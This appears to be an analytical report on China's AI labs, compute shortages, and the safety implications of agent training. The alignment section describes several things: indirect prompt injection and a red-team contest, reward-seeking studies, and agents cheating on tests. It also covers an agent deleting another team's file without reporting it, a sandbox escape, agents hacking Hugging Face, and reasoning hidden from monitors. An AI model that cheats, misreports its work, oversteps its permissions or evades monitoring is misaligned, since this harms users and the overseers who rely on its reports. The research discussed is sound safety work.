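Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu adopted OpenClaw or a variant of it in their cloud services. MiniMax and Moonshot released versions called MaxClaw and Kimi Claw. A district of Shenzhen offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies, and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw-based advances in robotics and industry. The central government was less enthusiastic, and Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies had received warnings not to install OpenClaw on work devices because of the security risks.

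This increased the use of Chinese models, according to figures from the bank HSBC that Gordon cites. In early February, Chinese models accounted for more tokens than American ones for the first time among the nine leading models on OpenRouter. That was about a month before the queues in Shenzhen, so developers had probably started the shift.

OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and it mainly attracts people who want to switch easily between models. Tokens are also a poor measure of revenue. At the list prices used earlier for a long agent job, Xiaomi would need to run five such jobs to match Anthropic's revenue from one on Claude Opus 4.6. Investors were still impressed, and MiniMax's shares rose 27% in less than a week. By mid-March they had gained more than 600% since the company's listing earlier in the year.

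OpenClaw also made it easier for a new company to compete. ChatGPT users get OpenAI's model with the product. OpenClaw users can switch models and keep everything else, so a laboratory can find customers without first building a popular app. This helps explain why Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Pro to work well in OpenClaw.

### Customers or research at Alibaba

In January, Lin said that meeting delivery commitments used the vast majority of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI and its American rivals could put huge amounts into research on the next generation of models. He announced his resignation on 3 March. According to Chinese media reports that Gordon cites, the Qwen team disagreed with the goals of Alibaba's leadership and complained that cloud customers sometimes got compute before the team did. Alibaba said it was keeping its policy of releasing open models.

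These reports don't establish why Lin left, but the complaint about compute matches what he had said publicly two months earlier. Agents are likely to make this conflict worse, because every customer who moves from chat to agents uses more of the chips that researchers need for their experiments, and the customer pays immediately.

### Tencent rebuilds

Tencent had the opposite problem, with plenty of products but a weak model. Its chatbot, Yuanbao, had 109 million users in early 2026, about a third as many as ByteDance's Doubao. Tencent hired Yao from OpenAI in December 2025, and he now heads its Hunyuan language models and the computing systems behind them.

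Yao told Tong, in a conversation translated in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*, that his team had completely rebuilt the systems for pretraining and reinforcement learning and made large changes to the training data and the tests. But before the new pretraining was ready, Yao sent his best post-training people to help improve Yuanbao. Many of the engineers didn't understand why, and he had to work hard to persuade them. He wanted to keep Yuanbao's users and earn the trust of the people who ran the product, because he would later need data and feedback from them.

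Yao called agents the core focus of every company that builds models, but he doesn't think a laboratory can build a good agent by training only on the work agents do. He thinks even a pure coding agent needs to be good at conversation, search, reasoning and following instructions. Tencent can use what it learns from a chatbot in its office and coding agents. Zhipu's approach is different, but less so than it sounds, because Zhipu also trained GLM-4.5 for general chat.

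A large company may have another advantage. Yao said in January that start-ups have to buy examples of programmers' work from a few data vendors, whereas a company with 100,000 employees could learn from the work its own staff already do. Good tasks for training agents are scarce, so this could matter a great deal. The advantage depends on whether employees are willing to let the company record their work.

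OpenAI, too, has brought its chat and agent products closer together, under a single executive.

### DeepSeek looks for money

DeepSeek, which had long relied on its founder's hedge fund, took outside investment for the first time in 2026. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from the founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July, an apparent record of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online.

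When the record first circulated, neither Liang nor DeepSeek confirmed that it was genuine, and Bloomberg could not verify it. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek then suspended a second round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. The suspension makes it likely that the record is broadly right, though some of its numbers may still be wrong.

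By this account, DeepSeek is even more committed than Zhipu to work other than chat. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that most of DeepSeek's revenue comes from businesses, and that in 2025 it considered closing its consumer products but kept them because their users were so loyal. Researchers are supposed to spend no more than half their time on required work, and can spend the rest on their own projects if chips are available.

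Liang also called agents "this year's rung" on a ladder, as translated in Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. The previous rung was chain-of-thought reasoning, which agents still use, and the next is continuous learning, in which a model would keep learning after its main training. He said he had no interest in building the next super-app.

### The compute gap

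"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang reportedly told the investors. Zhang's article for the Chinese news service Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, gives the main figures from the minutes. DeepSeek thought it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and was getting comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

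Liang also said that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for China's most advanced ones. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding on compute. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a rough check, assuming that DeepSeek used its 20,000 chips, each performing 3 × 10^14 operations a second (about 30% of an H100's rated speed) and costing $3 an hour.

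| Text used to train a model with 800 billion active parameters | Operations | Time on 20,000 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 trillion tokens, as for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 × 10^26 | 10 months | $0.4 billion |
| 536 trillion tokens, V4 Pro's ratio of text to active parameters | 2.6 × 10^27 | nearly 14 years | $7 billion |

DeepSeek could therefore pay for one run with the same amount of text as before, though the run would occupy all its chips for most of a year. If DeepSeek increased the text in proportion to the model's size, one run would cost roughly all the money it had raised. Experiments and reinforcement learning would add to the cost in either case.

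The figure of 800 billion is doubtful, because American laboratories don't publish their models' sizes. If a model with that many active parameters used 4% of its total for each token, as the large open models do, it would have 20 trillion parameters. That is above the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5, though an American laboratory could have a larger model or use a bigger share of its parameters. The comparison with China was also soon out of date, because Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the same month, has 104 billion active parameters.

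The gap in hardware is easier to measure from outside. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, because the heat a building can remove limits the power its chips can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three appeared to be running. Using Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

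A 910C has about 76% of the performance of an Nvidia H100, so Horinger is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of that range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

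Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 690,000 H100s, or some 60% of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. According to the leaked minutes, too, production is the main constraint on Huawei's newest systems, which Liang considered comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300.

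China's companies also have less to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Alibaba's planned investment in AI at more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in one year, an average of about $160 billion each.

### Ways around the shortage

Chinese laboratories can use more computing power than a comparison of data centres inside the two countries suggests. Some have rented it abroad. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than the big internet companies did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that it bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic supplier. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips.

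Chinese models also reach foreign customers through American hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure that secures America's advantage in chips also helps Chinese models spread. A company that releases its model's weights can leave much of the cost of running the model to others and keep more of its own chips for training.

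Laboratories can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It concluded that Chinese organisations are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the output of American models. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of trying to extract knowledge from Claude.

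Both routes became harder in November 2026, when new American rules restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures together were delaying new models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The Chinese companies could have an interest in making the rules sound harmful or futile, so their next release dates will be better evidence than their forecasts.

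### Has the field narrowed?

Despite the shortage, more companies now train very large models than in 2025. Xiaomi's and Microsoft's largest models both passed a trillion total parameters in the first half of 2026. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

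Meituan would at least have had enough computing power. Microsoft's first trillion-parameter model took about 6 × 10^24 operations. If Meituan's accelerators were as fast as Huawei's 910C and reached only 5% of their rated speed, 50,000 of them could perform that many in about six weeks. Keeping so many less familiar chips working together would be harder. If Meituan managed it, its result matters more for China than Xiaomi's, because American export controls would have less effect on a company that can train on these chips.

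Yao explained the speed of these newcomers by saying that although pretraining is very hard, Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once somebody has proved that it works. He thought China lacked people willing to take risks on unproven methods. Lin saw some benefit in scarcity, since a team with few chips has to design its algorithms and computing systems together, which a rich team has little reason to do.

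Tang was less optimistic in January. He warned that the gap with the United States might still be widening, and that the success of China's open models gave a flattering impression of its position because most American models remained closed. The newcomers' results partly support him. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was well behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 on professional tasks, despite its trillion parameters. Microsoft came closer to the leading base models, but it has far more money than most companies and access to technical information about OpenAI's models.

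Xiaomi, Microsoft and Meituan also had large businesses to pay for their models. An independent start-up has to raise the money from investors, as DeepSeek did, or earn it from customers, whose agents then use chips that its researchers also need. Moonshot shows that a start-up can still build one of the largest open models, but it relies on overseas compute that it may lose.

A company can now join the trillion-parameter group with fairly few chips by the standards of the leading companies. On the assumptions used above, DeepSeek's 20,000 chips could do in about 12 days as much computation as Microsoft used to pretrain its first trillion-parameter model. The 800-billion-active-parameter model that Liang described would take the same chips at least ten months.

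## What do the two changes mean for alignment and oversight?

Training models as agents and building them on stronger bases create different safety problems. An agent can do damage by acting, and its training may reward it for passing a test instead of doing what the user wants. A stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves people less to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both want shared limits on progress, but they disagree about what to measure, largely because OpenAI's proposed measure covers only the base model.

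### From answers to actions

A chatbot does harm mainly through what it writes, such as bad medical advice or instructions for making a weapon. Reviewers can judge its answers one at a time, and a filter can block a bad answer before anyone reads it. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look normal. Opening a customer list, compressing a file and sending an email are ordinary office work, but together they could amount to stealing the list. Blocking the agent's final message also wouldn't undo earlier actions, such as deleting a file.

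Checking an agent's work also takes much longer. A rollout of 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words, which takes about five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Software can monitor the steps as they happen, but its false alarms add up just as an agent's errors do. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of harmless jobs with 100 actions.

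*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, reports that the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

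Monitoring can still work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25. However, the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't rule out better-hidden ones.

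### Hostile instructions

People other than the user can give an agent instructions. The prompt contains the user's request along with every file, email and web page the agent opens, and the model has to work out which parts to obey. Suppose the shop's sales file had contained a line telling any AI system to send the file to a certain address. An agent with access to email could send it, whereas a chatbot with no tools could only repeat the line or write something misleading. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker never has to contact the agent directly.

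In March 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, reported on a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The contestants made nearly 600 attempts each on average, so the result doesn't show that a typical attack works. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt works 0.5% of the time, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will work.

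Developers can limit the damage through the harness. An agent that can't send email can't leak a file that way, and one that asks for approval, as OpenAI's Operator was supposed to, gives the user a chance to notice something odd. But OpenAI's Dots are useful partly because the user doesn't have to watch them, so asking for approval at every step would make them much less useful.

### Does training teach models to please the grader?

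Reward hacking can be a habit limited to one kind of test, without any general tendency to look for what a grader will reward. Safety researchers worry more about reward-seeking, in which a model tries to satisfy whatever it believes is scoring it, even on unfamiliar tasks. A reward-seeking agent might behave well only when it expects someone to check.

It's hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives an example with two ways of writing a repeated step in a program, a for-loop and a more compact list comprehension. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions, and the model starts to write them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

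Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore taught models that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, by training them further on invented documents that described these preferences. The model had less reason to suspect a test because this information was in its weights and not in the test question. The researchers repeated the procedure on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run and found that later versions sided more with the grader.

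Comparing versions from the same run is a good way to isolate the effect of training. But this run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strongly a released product would favour its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 is much weaker than o3, and a single course project isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

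One possible explanation is the variety of the training. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls this framework Trait Selection Decomposition and predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

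A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model starts out 10,000 times more likely to use a trick that suits one type of task than to ask itself what the grader wants. Each round of training that rewards a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.01. If there are T rounds, divided equally among N types of task, the general strategy gains from all T rounds and each special trick from only T/N. Afterwards, the ratio of the general strategy to any one trick is

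$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1.01^{\,T - T/N}$$

With 1,000 rounds on one type of task, the ratio doesn't change. With 10 types it rises to about 0.8, and with 20 types to about 1.3, so the general strategy overtakes the tricks. The mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, a forum post on the same idea, gives a similar result: the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it dominates.

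This matters because laboratories need varied environments to train agents for general work. But doing what the user asked also works across environments. Training favours reward-seeking over honest work only where the verifier rewards something the user wouldn't want, so the risk depends largely on how many environments have faulty tests. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

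### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 finished models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

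OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Both companies have invested heavily in agents, so training a model as an agent can't be enough by itself to make it cheat often. Even among Google's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

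The reason for the low rates is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic may have built better tests or trained their models more carefully to respect boundaries. A weaker model may also cheat more because it can't do the task properly. And a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but doesn't prevent a model from recognising the kind of test. Even a true rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million jobs.

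Cheating was more widespread on a set of hacking exercises. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 tasks with three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, all but one model cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. Telling them not to cheat, and that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated, and some switched from web searches to probing the test system. The warnings increased cheating in four models.

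So a clear instruction helps, but a developer can't rely on it. Cheating also makes tests of ability less trustworthy, and NIST, the American standards agency, warns that it already makes agents harder to evaluate.

Anthropic found in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive and evaded monitoring in situations outside their training, according to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026). If this holds for other models, a developer that fixes faulty coding tests may also prevent worse behaviour elsewhere.

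### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A model's written reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about why it acted. If an agent writes that it can just print the expected number because the tests check only the final total, a monitor can catch the plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced evaluations of how much this reasoning reveals. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on those evaluations, reports that monitors do better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only the actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

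Stronger base models weaken this method because they need to write down less of their reasoning. To multiply 17 by 24, a weak model may have to write 340 and 68 and then add them, while a stronger one can go straight to 408. A stronger model could also plan to cheat without writing down the steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing down its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

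This gives larger base models a safety disadvantage unrelated to faulty rewards. It also suggests that developers could sometimes use a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that answers quickly. They would pay for more tokens but have more reasoning to inspect.

Post-training has a more mixed effect. OpenAI also tested whether models can control what appears in their reasoning when asked to, which would help a model hide a plan, and most did this badly. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the gains shrank with size. More post-training and more time to reason both reduced control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise treats easier monitoring as a possible by-product of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training that may teach a model to please its grader could therefore also make that behavior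 easier for people to detect, at least for now.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November Pachocki published the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits. They would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wrote that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods improve, but that a laboratory should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each one.

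*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI named no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. OpenAI argues that cautious laboratories fall behind without shared rules. It says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result.

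Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own pretraining losses and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan sees three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses what happens in reinforcement learning. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. 凤凰网 and 极客慢生活 report these figures:

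| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The nearly identical losses of the first three models also support SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss barely changed but the score rose from 130 to 140.

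Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to any token with a Z in it, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick, giving a probability of one in a billion to the correct token in one of every thousand places, would raise the average loss by about 0.02, which is most of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

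Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They're less sure about borderline cases, such as when a laboratory switches to a different training objective for other reasons.

Third, Kaplan argues that limiting only pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. The o3 experiment gives this argument some support, but Gray Swan's results make it less certain, because Anthropic trains on thousands of environments and its models still cheat relatively rarely. A laboratory that rushed to expand its reinforcement learning with poorly checked environments would be a bigger worry.

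### Which change drives capability?

A limit on perplexity would slow progress a lot if most new ability comes from better base models, but laboratories could keep improving their models within the limit if most of it comes from post-training. Kaplan's table shows that both contribute. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a stronger base model, and o3 scored 22 points higher with about the same base model.

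Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the split across 19 open reasoning models, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. The analysis predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from two things:

score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base + c × release date

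Among models with equally good bases, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (the value of c). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so c is 52% of their rate, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading laboratories, particularly if a limit made them put all their effort into post-training. The 52% figure may also be too high, because some open models were trained on the output of closed models with stronger base models, and a limit on those base models would have made that output worse.

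The timing of progress also points to post-training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models account for this acceleration, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. A natural explanation is that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. That would favour Kaplan's view, though the companies were also changing many other things.

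We can't separate the two causes in the newest models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than the company's earlier models and is much more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. But Anthropic may well have improved its post-training too, so the lower loss may not explain all of the gain in capability.

The same report does give a reason to prefer perplexity to a limit on computing power. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less. A limit above that figure would have allowed all of those models, however good they were, whereas perplexity falls when a laboratory finds a more efficient method. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point.

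Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit but doubt it would last on its own. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter systems within the limit. Laboratories would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use. If the limit were lifted or broken, they could apply all of these methods at once and quickly catch up. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic shares the concern about progress made during a pause.

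Perplexity may be a better guide to how well people can monitor a model than to how capable it is. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Wang and colleagues' finding links unwritten reasoning to pretraining. A limit on pretraining could therefore help keep reasoning visible even if post-training continued to make models more capable, but it would do little about faulty rewards.

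Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. His main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has adopted time-based limits. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

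## Is it a paradigm change?

The move to agents is a paradigm change only in a loose sense. It has changed how laboratories judge their models and which resources they run short of, but much of it began with the reasoning models of late 2024. The return to larger base models isn't a paradigm change in any useful sense.

### What the word means

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the term "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it in two main senses, which he distinguished in a later postscript. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a piece of work so successful that other scientists learn their field by copying it, as physics students do when they work through Newton's treatment of falling bodies. In the broad sense, it is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, methods and standards for a good answer.

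Most research takes place within a paradigm. Kuhn called this normal science. Sometimes results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate until researchers lose confidence in it and adopt a rival. In the late eighteenth century, for example, chemists stopped explaining fire as the release of a substance called phlogiston and began explaining it as combination with oxygen. Kuhn argued that people on either side of such a change may disagree about which problems matter or what counts as a solution.

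In the AI industry, "paradigm" usually means a new main method, product or bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues apply the word to pretraining followed by fine-tuning, to a way of organising training data, and to agents with a permanent workspace. By that standard, a field can go through several paradigms in five years.

Both senses suggest checking whether the laboratories changed what they train models to do, how they measure success, which resources they are short of, and which examples of good work they copy. They also suggest checking whether these changes were abrupt. A gradual change could still count in the loose sense, but in Kuhn's revolutions one way of working replaces another.

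### Where others draw the lines

*The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by Yao Shunyu, divides AI development into two halves. In the first, researchers made progress by inventing methods such as search, scaling and reasoning. Then reinforcement learning began to generalise, so that one recipe could handle software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Yao concluded that choosing problems and measuring real progress would now matter more than inventing training methods. Alibaba's experience with ROME fits this well, since its team discarded most of its candidate tasks. But much of the team's work also went into new ways of assigning credit and keeping training stable, so inventing training methods still matters.

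In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), Ben Thompson divides AI development since ChatGPT into three periods. The first began with ChatGPT and the second with o1, when models started to reconsider their answers before giving them. He dates the third to December 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, suddenly seemed able to finish jobs that took hours. Thompson attributes much of this to the harness, which lets an agent run its code, detect failures and try again without involving the user.

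Zhang and colleagues add a fourth period after chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They call it the OpenClaw era, in which an agent keeps its files, logs and permissions between jobs and reuses procedures that worked before. An agent that prepares a monthly sales report could start from last month's files and instructions. Jason Willems, who builds tools for agents, describes five "acts" in *LLMs: The Fifth Act*, but admits that the first four largely happened in parallel.

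| Account | Periods | What the latest one adds |
|---|---|---|
| Yao | Two halves, divided around 2025 | A focus on choosing and measuring problems |
| Thompson | ChatGPT, o1, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | A harness that lets the agent check its work |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot, Thinking, Agent, OpenClaw | A permanent workspace and reusable skills |
| Willems | Pretraining, post-training, tools, thinking, agents | Goals in place of prompts |

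These accounts disagree about the latest break, but all of them treat reasoning or reinforcement learning as a turning point. Sang and colleagues also say the move from scripted to trained agents began with o1. One could therefore argue that reasoning models were the real break and agents are their main application.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot puts less emphasis on paradigm changes of any kind. On this view, laboratories are still scaling, with better architectures, optimisers and data. According to ChinaTalk's summary of his January 2026 talk, Moonshot used the Muon optimiser to double what a model learns from each token, and its new form of attention, Kimi Linear, processes long inputs 6 to 10 times faster.

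### What changed in the work

The training objective changed less than talk of a new era suggests. If a rollout has only one step, the formula given earlier for training agents becomes the formula for training chatbots. Laboratories extended the old objective to cover many steps, and they still start by training a network to predict the next token.

Developers changed their measures of success more. OpenAI's contractors judged InstructGPT by reading its answers. Developers later tested reasoning models on contest problems, checking whether they reached the right answer. A coding agent has to produce a working program. Zhang and colleagues call this "task closure", and describe a matching change in training data, from pairs of instructions and responses to records of states, actions and observations.

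The resources in short supply have also changed. Besides the text and people to rank answers that chatbot developers needed, agent developers need working environments with reliable tests, and enough chips to run long rollouts in them. Thompson adds that agents need many ordinary processors, because their tools don't run on AI chips.

In Kuhn's narrow sense, a paradigm is a piece of work that other researchers copy. InstructGPT was that work for chatbots. No agent has clearly filled the same role since, and many methods for training agents modify GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 made popular. By this test, the paradigm change came with reasoning models.

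### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon measures old chat models and new agents on one scale, so it can be used to test whether the change was abrupt. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version.

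METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR looks for cheating before it fits a curve, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

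The four hours in a four-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

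| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week |

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR's later fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days (95% range 104 to 158), or about sevenfold growth a year. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, or about tenfold growth a year.

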